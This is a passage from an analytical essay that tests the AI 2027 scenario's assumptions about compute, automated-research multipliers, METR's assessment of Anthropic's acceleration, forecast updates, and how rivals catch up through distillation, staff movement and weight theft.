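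This weakens one of the ways in which more chips produce a lead in AI 2027. In Dean's table, Agent-1 needs 650,000 H100-equivalents for eight months, which only a handful of developers could spare. But a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs 100,000 H100s for about 39 days, so a rival with a small fraction of the leader's compute can carry one out.

More chips can still extend a company's lead by letting it run more experiments, and AI 2027 relies on this more than on larger training runs. By late 2027 in the scenario, OpenBrain uses nearly twice as many chips for experiments as for training, and its lead grows because it finds better methods faster. Anthropic's record fits this part of the scenario better than the part about giant runs, because better methods seem to account for most of its progress. But a lead gained through experiments is harder to predict, because Dean can calculate the size of a training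 run by multiplying six numbers, while no comparable formula gives the number of good ideas a company will get from a million chips.

A company could also return to larger runs whenever they became worthwhile. Dylan Patel forecasts that Anthropic will have 5 gigawatts at the end of 2026, enough for about 4.5 million H100-equivalents if each needs 1.1 kilowatts. With 40 per cent of them, Anthropic could complete a run the size of Agent-1's in about three months. 机器之心 also reports that Kaplan predicts a developer could stay at the frontier with runs of no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, even if it put no limits on its own research. If he is right, the ability to train much larger models matters less to the leader than AI 2027 assumes.

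Anthropic's next large pre-training run may provide some evidence about the forecast. The company has postponed the run until January 2027, and Nesov guesses that it will use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is more compute than OpenBrain uses to train Agent-0 in AI 2027, and less than half of what it uses for Agent-1. OpenBrain finishes training Agent-2 in March 2027, using thirteen times as much compute as Nesov's estimate for Anthropic's run.

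## How automated research is meant to widen a small lead

During 2027 in the scenario, OpenBrain stops building much larger models and turns its chips over to AI systems that look for better training methods. Those methods produce better AI researchers, which find the next methods sooner. A rival a few months behind reaches each stage later, so its research is slower at any given time. How much this widens the lead depends on how far AI can speed up research and whether the rival can later reach the same speed.

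### The progress multiplier

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines the progress multiplier as how many times faster the leading company improves its algorithms with its normal use of AI than it would without any AI built after 2024. The comparison assumes that the company adds little compute in either case. The multiplier includes the time spent waiting for experiments to finish, so it is usually far smaller than the speed-up in a single task such as coding.

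The table combines the multipliers in the scenario with those in *Takeoff Forecast*, which supplies the last two.

| Date in the story | OpenBrain's AI | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| Just before January 2027 | Latest version of Agent-1 | 2 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman coder | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 after more training | 10 |
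| August 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 |
| November 2027 | AI vastly better at research than the best humans | 250 |
| December 2027 | AI vastly better than the best humans at every intellectual task | 2,000 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland turn multipliers into dates by estimating how long human researchers would need for each step without AI or extra compute. Going from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher would take about four years, the next step 19 years and the last one 95. With AI doing the research, the median times shrink to about four months, four months and two months. These estimates are very uncertain, and the 80 per cent range for the 19-year step runs from 2.3 to 380 years.

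Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that the multipliers come from small surveys and a good deal of judgement. For the superhuman coder, they assumed that coding would become about a hundred times faster and asked what a research team could do with that. The team could give all its chips to the most promising project for a while, run smaller experiments, catch bugs before they wasted computing time, and test more things at once. Together these gains came to a multiplier of 5.8. Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on 5, while the scenario uses 4.

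The same method gave a speed-up of 417 for the superhuman AI researcher, which Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected as too high. They used two other methods, which gave 26 and 24. In the first, they imagine every researcher thinking 30 times faster with no more chips, so each has a thirtieth of the compute per hour of thought. They guess that this would cut progress per hour of thought to 22 per cent of its previous level, for an overall speed-up of about 7 (30 × 0.22). They then triple that for having 30 times as many researchers, multiply it by 2.5 for making them all as good as the company's best, and make a deduction because copies of one AI share the same blind spots.

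The 22 per cent figure is the weakest part of the estimate. It started with a poll of six AI safety researchers, whose median answer was that they would work 60 per cent as fast with a tenth of the compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40 per cent because frontier research uses more compute, then extrapolated from a tenth of the compute to a thirtieth. A multiplier of 25 is a reasonable guess on that evidence, but so are 10 and 60.

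### Two uses for the same chips

OpenBrain needs chips both to run its AI researchers and to run the experiments they design. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, it uses 6 per cent of its compute in June 2027 to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3 and 25 per cent for experiments. By September, it has 300,000 copies of Agent-4, which each think roughly 50 times faster than a person and are better at AI research than any human. But algorithmic progress is only 50 times faster than it would be without AI, because OpenBrain doesn't have enough chips to test all their ideas.

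A rival with half as many chips can therefore run half as many AI researchers and half as many experiments. If progress is proportional to these inputs, the rival's research moves at half the speed, even if its AI is just as good.

A rival's AI probably won't be as good, because OpenBrain keeps its best model to itself. It withholds Agent-2 in January 2027, partly because the model could be dangerous and partly to concentrate on its own research. If OpenBrain sold access, any competitor could rent the same AI researcher, and they would differ only in their chips. OpenBrain does release Agent-3-mini in July, but by then its internal models have already given it a research multiplier of at least 10. Keeping a model private also frees chips that would otherwise serve customers, though OpenBrain gives up the revenue from those customers.

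METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot experiment, provides some direct evidence of how much a newer model helps researchers. Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The task was narrow and success was easy to measure, so the advantage could be smaller in open-ended research.

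### How a steady lag can hide a growing gap

Suppose two companies make algorithmic progress at the same ordinary rate, with the rival six months behind the leader. The leader then builds an AI that makes its research ten times faster. Over the next six months, the leader makes five years of ordinary progress, while the rival makes half a year and reaches the point where the leader's speed-up began. The rival now gets the same AI. It is still six months behind on the calendar, but the capability gap has grown from half a year of ordinary progress to five years.

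The lag grows if the rival has less useful AI or fewer chips. In the last column below, the rival has a multiplier of 5 instead of 10. Gaps are in years of ordinary progress.

| Months since the leader's speed-up | Leader's progress | Rival that reaches 10 | Rival that reaches only 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Gap 0.5, lag 6 months | Gap 0.5, lag 6 months |
| 6 | 5 years | Gap 5, lag 6 months | Gap 5, lag 6 months |
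| 18 | 15 years | Gap 5, lag 6 months | Gap 10, lag 12 months |
| 30 | 25 years | Gap 5, lag 6 months | Gap 15, lag 18 months |

The example includes only algorithmic progress. If compute contributes half of all progress and keeps growing at its old rate, a multiplier of 10 on algorithmic progress makes total progress 5.5 times faster, and the six-month lag equals about two and three-quarter years of progress at the original pace.

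A rival's lag in months grows only if the rival moves more slowly than the leader did at the same stage. In August 2027, DeepCent has a multiplier of 10 and OpenBrain 25, but DeepCent is two months behind, and OpenBrain's multiplier two months earlier was also 10. DeepCent is moving as fast as OpenBrain did at that stage, so the lag should stay at two months, and in the scenario it does until October. This seems inconsistent with Kokotajlo and colleagues' explanation that DeepCent is slower mainly because it lacks compute. Since DeepCent has fewer chips than OpenBrain had in June, it should be slower than OpenBrain was then.

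A large gap also lasts only while there is more to discover. If the two companies in the table ran out of useful improvements after the equivalent of ten years of ordinary progress, the leader would reach that point in month 12. The rival would reach it in month 18 with a multiplier of 10, or in month 30 with a multiplier of 5. The leader would therefore have six to eighteen months to make its advantage permanent.

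### Whether experiments cap the gains

The main objection to AI 2027's multipliers is that ideas for better AI have to be tested, and tests need chips. If a company had a million AI researchers but no additional chips, the researchers would spend most of their time waiting for results.

Economists express this as a question about how far labour can replace compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model algorithmic progress with two equations:

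- dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ
- F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

A is the quality of the company's algorithms, and F is its research effort, which combines research compute K with labour L from people and AI. θ sets the general productivity of research, γ sets the weight on compute, φ describes whether ideas get easier or harder to find, and λ accounts for effort wasted when many researchers work at once. The most important parameter is σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for scarce compute, but if it is below 1, adding labour can increase research effort only up to a limit set by the amount of compute.

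The effect of extra labour on research effort depends heavily on σ. The table shows how many times research effort grows as labour increases, with compute fixed and labour and compute weighted equally. At σ = 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |
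| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No ceiling |

In the top row, research can't reach AI 2027's multiplier of 50 unless AI makes each experiment far more informative. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that research with a tenth of the compute would go 40 per cent as fast, which is close to the middle row but puts slightly less weight on compute.

Whitfill and Wu ask when better AI could improve algorithms explosively without more chips. If σ is above 1, explosive growth requires φ + λ to exceed 1. Earlier research on the returns to AI research suggests this is possible, though the evidence is mixed. If σ is below 1, φ must exceed 1, meaning each improvement makes the next one easier to find. In that case, human researchers alone would have been enough to cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

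Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period computing became much cheaper compared with researchers' salaries, and the companies used far more of it per employee. If the companies were replacing labour with compute, σ is about 2.6. But their models were also getting bigger, so a realistic experiment needed more compute. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments near the size of the largest models, instead of raw compute, σ was about zero, meaning that labour could hardly replace experiments.

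We can't tell from the data which of the two results is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of full-size experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Their staff numbers also include people who don't do research.

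Smaller training runs strengthen the argument that automated research can widen a small lead. A full-size experiment needs as much compute as the training run it replicates, so a company that stays at the frontier with runs of 10²⁶ FLOP can run several such experiments a year.

Better researchers may also learn more from each experiment. Whitfill and Wu's second model includes the benefit of predicting large-scale results from small tests, but treats it as fixed. If AI systems became better than people at making those predictions, the ceiling would rise with their ability. Kokotajlo and Lifland rely most on this kind of skill, which they call research taste. They asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster a company would progress if everyone were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, of which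 they attribute a factor of 3.25 to choosing better experiments. They think AI could eventually choose experiments at least a thousand times better than the best humans. Their highest multipliers depend on that figure, which nobody has evidence for.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also lists human labour, data and the compute for running AI researchers as possible bottlenecks, since each could become scarce as the others grow. Human labour would be a bottleneck if AI could do most research tasks but not all. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI replacing human researchers when research tasks can't easily substitute for one another. In this model, adding copies of the same AI helps less and less unless AI also takes over tasks that only people could do before. AI 2027 still has a human bottleneck in June 2027, when removing OpenBrain's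 remaining human researchers would halve its research speed.

If experiments do determine how fast research goes, the leader's advantage comes more from its chips than from its AI, and this limits how far it can pull away. Suppose research speed depends only on the number of chips available for experiments, and every company's chips grow 3.4-fold a year. A rival's lag then settles at the time it needs to reach the leader's current number of chips. A leader with twice as many chips would stay nearly seven months ahead. The lag would keep growing only if the leader's relative advantage in chips also grew.

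### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI now speeds up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to late October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

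*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic could also remove non-public information from the published assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a sensible reason for a company protecting a lead, but outsiders can't check the strongest part of METR's case as a result. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

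METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other defensible analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

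The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, and METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, in which case 1.9 probably exaggerates the change. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case a comparison based on everyone's models could understate its recent progress. Neither explanation implies that Anthropic's research is accelerating more than its competitors', and METR did not inspect any other company in the same way.

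Unreleased models also affect the result. According to Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public models alone could be explained by a single jump when Mythos appeared, followed by progress at the old rate. Internal models released or tested since then make that explanation much harder to defend, and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent, but stressed that this was very uncertain. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, which fits what Anthropic later disclosed about the modest size of its training runs. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research speeding up further over the next year. However, Anthropic removed the analysis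 of specific bottlenecks, which makes this finding less useful to the debate over compute than it might have been.

### How much faster the researchers must be

Doubling overall progress requires much more than doubling researchers' output. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's part in it, she uses a range of 2 to 3. Better algorithms depend on experimental compute as well as researchers' labour. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, so her rough estimate is a 10-fold increase in labour.

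Anthropic's staff informally reported an uplift of about 12 from internal models, meaning they got as much done in a day as they otherwise would in about 12. This is surprisingly close to the forecast. People often overestimate such numbers, though, and opinion has shifted fast. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged even a fourfold uplift very unlikely.

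Cotra's squaring rule is the σ = 1 row of the table above. If σ were 0.5 and labour and compute were equally important, no amount of AI labour could make research more than twice as productive. A 2.5-fold speed-up from labour alone would therefore be strong evidence against the more pessimistic view of bottlenecks.

Anthropic's acceleration may not have come from labour alone. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips too. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If labour and research compute grow at the same rate, labour accounts for 55 per cent of the gain. Applying that share to METR's 80 per cent gives 44 per cent, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's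 share is below half.

METR's finding doesn't resolve this, because it concerns training compute rather than the chips used for experiments. But Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from Anthropic's incentives, so the share he attributes to it is also an estimate. If he is right, the acceleration depends more on having spare chips, and a competitor that can rent enough of them could reproduce much of it.

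Anthropic may have reached a rate of progress that its own safety policy treats as a concern. The policy's threshold is twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also finds it plausible that the company's mid-July models had crossed an early-warning threshold. The review agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

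### The authors' forecasts through 2026

The AI 2027 team began 2026 expecting a slower transition than in its scenario. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, published in December 2025, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's earlier model had. Much of the difference came from lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. In August 2026, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

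METR's assessment changed the forecasters' minds within days. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the assessment implies AI was speeding up overall progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of reaching that speed by November. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down, and they put the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent.

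The definition of a superhuman AI researcher has become a little looser. In 2025 the AI had to match the best human researcher while working 30 times faster and running in 30 times as many copies as the company had researchers. The 2026 definition is met roughly when a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. The two should be close in practice, but they aren't quite the same prediction.

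Lifland and colleagues reached the new date in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up from each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
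| Keep only the model's simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last date is later if the simulations must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May. In the scenario, OpenBrain has its superhuman AI researcher in August 2027.

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them start from data about one company over about a year. The February date also depends on selecting the few simulations that match a measurement to which the model had given a very low probability. This assumes that both the measurement and the model are right, though either could be wrong. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter urgent. They say there may be errors in the modelling, though probably none large enough to change the main conclusion, and they could not firmly establish why their model had not predicted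 the speed-up.

They also say that the measured acceleration is five months ahead of AI 2027. That figure depends on how you convert overall progress into a progress multiplier. The scenario assumes that algorithms contribute half of all progress, so an overall pace of 1.7 corresponds to a multiplier of 2.4 (½ × 2.4 + ½ × 1 = 1.7). OpenBrain passes that multiplier around the end of 2026, as Agent-2 takes over from Agent-1. Under this conversion, Anthropic would be one to three months ahead of OpenBrain.

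Research acceleration is ahead of the scenario, which is also surprising because capabilities have been behind it. As recently as August, the team thought progress was running at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. Current AI may be more useful for research than they expected at its level of ability, or some of the acceleration METR attributes to AI may come from something else, such as Tadepalli's additional research compute.

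There is still considerable evidence for the new forecast. Earlier expectations look too cautious even on METR's central estimate. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In August 2025, experts surveyed for *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* gave a median 20 per cent chance that the pace of progress would triple by 2029, and superforecasters, who have outstanding forecasting records, gave 8 per cent. Little more than a year later, METR considered a threefold acceleration at one company possible and a twofold one likely.

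## How rivals catch up through shared ideas, copying and theft

Rivals can benefit from the leader's research without repeating it, by reading its papers, hiring its staff, learning from its products or stealing its work. If they can keep doing this, faster research at the leading company also speeds up its competitors, and the capability gap widens much less than AI 2027 forecasts.

| Route | What a rival gains | What it still lacks |
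|---|---|---|
| Published research | An idea, and evidence that it works | Data, code and settings that the developer kept back |
| Staff who change employer | Unpublished methods, and knowledge of what failed | The model, the data and everything found after they left |
| Knowing that a thing can be done | A goal worth spending money on | The method |
| Distillation from a public model | Many of the model's skills, learned from its answers | The methods behind it, and any model the developer hasn't released |
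| Open-weight release | A complete model to run, retrain or distil | Usually the training data and the full recipe |
| Theft of methods | The leader's current recipe | The trained model |
| Theft of weights (a model's trained parameters) | A working copy of the leader's AI | Later improvements |

None of these routes gives a rival more chips, which limits what it can do even with a good idea. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed well-known improvements from small language models to see how much compute each one saved. Together, the improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. The researchers then compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach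 a better one, so its advantage grew with scale.

They extrapolate that the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88 per cent (on a logarithmic scale) of the efficiency gains they could explain up to 2023. Researchers published both changes, so every developer could read about them, but the developers with the most compute gained the most. The largest models in these experiments had under 30 million parameters, so the figures for frontier models are much less certain.

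### The theft of Agent-2

OpenBrain's methods leak throughout the AI 2027 scenario. Its employees go to parties and share houses with people from other AI companies, and many of its secrets are simple enough to pass on in conversation. Chinese intelligence has followed its research for years. Russia steals methods too, but gets little use from them because it has no notable AI project.

A model's weights become more valuable than methods once the model can do research. In AI 2027, a rival that stole Agent-1 in early 2026 could speed up its own research by nearly 50 per cent. In February 2027, China steals Agent-2, which can triple the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. The theft gives the Chinese company DeepCent, which was about six months behind in mid-2026, a copy of OpenBrain's best model. DeepCent still has to get the model running efficiently and train it further, but by August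 it is two months behind.

The stolen copy of Agent-2 goes out of date quickly. OpenBrain builds Agent-3 in March, and its progress multiplier rises from 4 in March to 10 in June. From the start of March to the end of July, it makes at least two and a half years of ordinary algorithmic progress (3 months × 4 + 2 months × 10 = 32 months). DeepCent couldn't stay close for long with Agent-2 alone, but it also keeps receiving OpenBrain's newer methods until August, when the American government catches China's last spy. After that, DeepCent has to train its own models, and Kokotajlo and colleagues expect the gap to grow.

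China's position in the scenario therefore depends on a steady supply of methods as well as on one theft. The White House responds to the theft by tightening OpenBrain's security, which makes later thefts harder. The theft happens before the story splits into two endings, so neither ending shows how far behind DeepCent would have been without it.

### How fast the cost of matching a model falls

Researchers can measure catch-up by asking how much less training compute it takes each year to reach a given capability. Ho and colleagues estimated a sixfold yearly reduction, using this equation:

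- C = k × log F + b

C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average across three generations of Meta's Llama models, which were used because the models within each generation had the same methods at different sizes. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

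The three generations gave quite different values of k, so the true figure could be anywhere from no reduction to a fiftyfold reduction. Ho and colleagues also found a faster rate, about ninefold, when they followed the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models. They excluded distilled models to isolate the effect of each model's own training compute. That makes sense for measuring research progress, but distillation is one of the main ways that rivals catch up.

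MIRI's estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls 16- to 60-fold a year includes gains from distillation. It uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, with thresholds set five points apart. For each threshold, the author found the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them, then fitted a line to estimate how fast the compute needed fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across the thresholds was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement was nearly 60-fold.

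The median was still 16 after the author removed two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, though the average fell to 44. This mostly refutes the objection that those two models drove the result, and the critic accepted the correction. A more serious problem is that the results for individual thresholds range from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year, so the average depends heavily on how the author weights them.

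Some of the measured gain also comes from having models reason for longer before answering. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after the company's Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. But the newer model costs more to use because it generates much more text to reach an answer. The author expects a gain of about 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 200.

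Suppose a leader trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP for $100 million. The table shows what it would take to match that model a year later if chip prices stayed the same. The last column shows how long a rival with a tenth of the leader's training compute would have to wait to match the model with a training run of the same length.

| Yearly reduction | Compute needed after a year | Cost after a year | Wait for a rival with a tenth of the compute |
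|---|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $17 million | 9 months |
| 16-fold | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $6 million | 7 months |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $1.7 million | 5 months |

The waiting times assume that the rival's compute grows 3.4-fold a year, the rate Dean forecasts for the leader. If better methods add a sixfold gain a year, what the rival can achieve with its compute grows about 20-fold a year (6 × 3.4), so it makes up a tenfold shortage in about nine months. With more chips alone, it would need nearly two years.

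The choice of estimate greatly affects who can afford to copy a model, but it matters much less for a well-funded competitor. Using the 60-fold estimate instead of the 6-fold one cuts the cost by 90 per cent but shortens the wait by only four months. Both rates come from years in which developers released most of their best models fairly quickly, so they don't measure how fast a rival could catch up with a model it had never been able to use.

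### Diminishing returns to compute

Small developers might eventually catch up even if the leaders keep increasing their spending. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, base this argument on a standard scaling law, a formula that relates a model's loss to the compute used to train it:

- L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

L is the loss and C is effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. More compute lowers the loss toward a floor of 1.7, with diminishing returns. In the comparison, one developer always spends $1,000 on a model, while a leader starts at the same amount but multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. Better chips and methods raise the small developer's effective compute 3.9-fold a year (1.4 × 2.8). The leader's rises about 14-fold because its budget grows too.

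The leader pulls ahead at first, and the difference in loss peaks after a little over three years. It then shrinks as both models approach the same floor, but in the equations it is still 44 per cent of its peak after ten years and 6 per cent after twenty. This decline is far too slow to affect the race in AI 2027, where OpenBrain goes from a superhuman coder to superintelligence in nine months.

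The same formula does suggest that a modest advantage in chips gives only a modest advantage in performance. A leader with twice its rival's effective compute would get about 10 per cent closer to the floor, and one with ten times as much would get 30 per cent closer.

The evidence for convergence is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that cheap commercial models had been catching up with the best ones on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. But when they compared models by number of parameters, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap appeared to be constant or growing. They also doubt that the argument for convergence applies to reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which can teach a model things that aren't in human text. Dean forecasts that these methods will make up most of the leading company's training in 2027.

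*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, shows that whether the gap closes also depends on what you measure. If a measure has a maximum, such as 100 per cent on a test, everyone whose effective compute keeps growing exponentially ends up close to it. The gap on a measure with no maximum closes only when performance grows more slowly than log log C, where C is effective compute. That is extremely slow, and many useful measures grow faster.

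A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time. In Whitfill and colleagues' data on open-weight models, ten times the training compute gave a time horizon about 2.8 times as long. If a leader kept a tenfold compute advantage at that ratio, its rival's time horizon would be about three and a half hours when the leader's was ten hours, and about 360 hours when the leader's was 1,000. By then both would do almost every one-hour task correctly, so a test made of one-hour tasks would show almost no gap.

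Similarly, a cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so the best chess program has no practical advantage over the phone when playing a human, though it still has one when the two play each other. Performance against other programs is the more relevant comparison for competing companies and for governments worried about each other's cyberattacks. AI 2027 also concerns the speed of research, which has no obvious maximum until useful discoveries start to run out.

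### How much of the frontier is scale

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) makes the best statistical case that training compute matters more than secret methods. It uses MMLU-Pro scores for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to estimate how much of each score came from training compute, release date and developer. Compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier, and the paper concludes that developers without access to rapidly growing compute will probably fall behind there.

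Methods mattered much more for smaller models. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a low score on the test fell 50-fold, and some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others. This partly supports the argument for convergence, since older capabilities came to require much less compute while frontier capabilities still required a lot.

The frontier estimate relies on outsiders' guesses about private models, and one of those guesses looks too high. Mertens and colleagues put GPT-4.5's training compute at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, thirteen times what Dean gives for OpenAI's largest run of 2024. With Dean's figure, compute at the frontier would have grown about 400-fold over the period instead of 5,000-fold. If the other estimates stayed the same, scale would explain about 80% of the improvement in the top score instead of more than 100%. When Mertens and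 colleagues repeated the analysis without the most doubtful guesses, they still found that scale was the main cause.

A larger limitation is that the study excluded reasoning models from its analysis. When the ten in its dataset were added, progress at the frontier appeared less dependent on scale. The study also ends before Anthropic set records with training runs of less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

Scale may explain little of the gap between two leading companies at one moment, even if it explains most of the frontier's rise over several years. Mertens and colleagues estimate that doubling a model's training compute would raise a score of 80 per cent to about 84. Among models from the same developer, compute efficiency varied by a factor of 41 between the best tenth and the worst tenth. OpenBrain has only twice DeepCent's compute in 2027, so DeepCent could easily make up for a smaller training run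 with a good method. It therefore matters a great deal whether rivals can get hold of the leader's methods.

### Accusations of distillation

Some apparent improvements in methods are really improvements in data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay from February 2026, gives the example of nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks, seven years later and at about a six-hundredth of the cost. The author, who reports having no experience of training language models, guesses that cheaper hardware reduced the cost by a factor of 6, better learning methods by 5, engineering by 2.5 and better data by 8. The essay also notes that companies spend billions of dollars a year on data written by experts.

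A rival can get some of the benefit of that data without buying it, by training on the answers of a model that has already learned from it. Developers routinely do this with their own models. The dispute is over companies that use a competitor's model this way without permission.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September, Anthropic attributed distillation campaigns to seven Chinese developers, including one campaign of 151 million exchanges that it blamed on Alibaba, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), which summarizes a report in The Hacker News.

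Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made similar accusations that month in a joint advisory (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies think distillation is central to the companies' strategy and makes developing a frontier model significantly faster and cheaper.

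The agencies say that DeepSeek used distillation to train both R1 and V3, the model that AI 2027 uses as an example of brilliant researchers making up for a shortage of chips. If so, part of DeepSeek's apparent efficiency came from American companies' spending, and would be harder to repeat without access to their models.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. Billions of tokens are also few compared with the trillions developers use for pre-training. Distillation on this scale probably replaces some expensive post-training, such as learning to reason and write code, but the rival still has to do its own pre-training or start from an open-weight model. The accusers also have their own interests, since Anthropic competes with these companies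 and the American government wants to stay ahead of China.

Distillation may be difficult to block. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that developers may be able to stop direct campaigns fairly easily, but not the purchase of conversations from third parties. China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain its models.

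### What secrecy would close

A company can block several of the ways rivals catch up by keeping its best model to itself. Rivals can't distil a model they can't use, and they learn less about what is possible. In AI 2027, OpenBrain withholds Agent-2 and lets only a small group know what it can do. Rivals can then catch up mainly through staff and theft, and the government later restricts both through security clearances and surveillance. Anthropic applied a mild version of the same policy when it redacted parts of METR's assessment.

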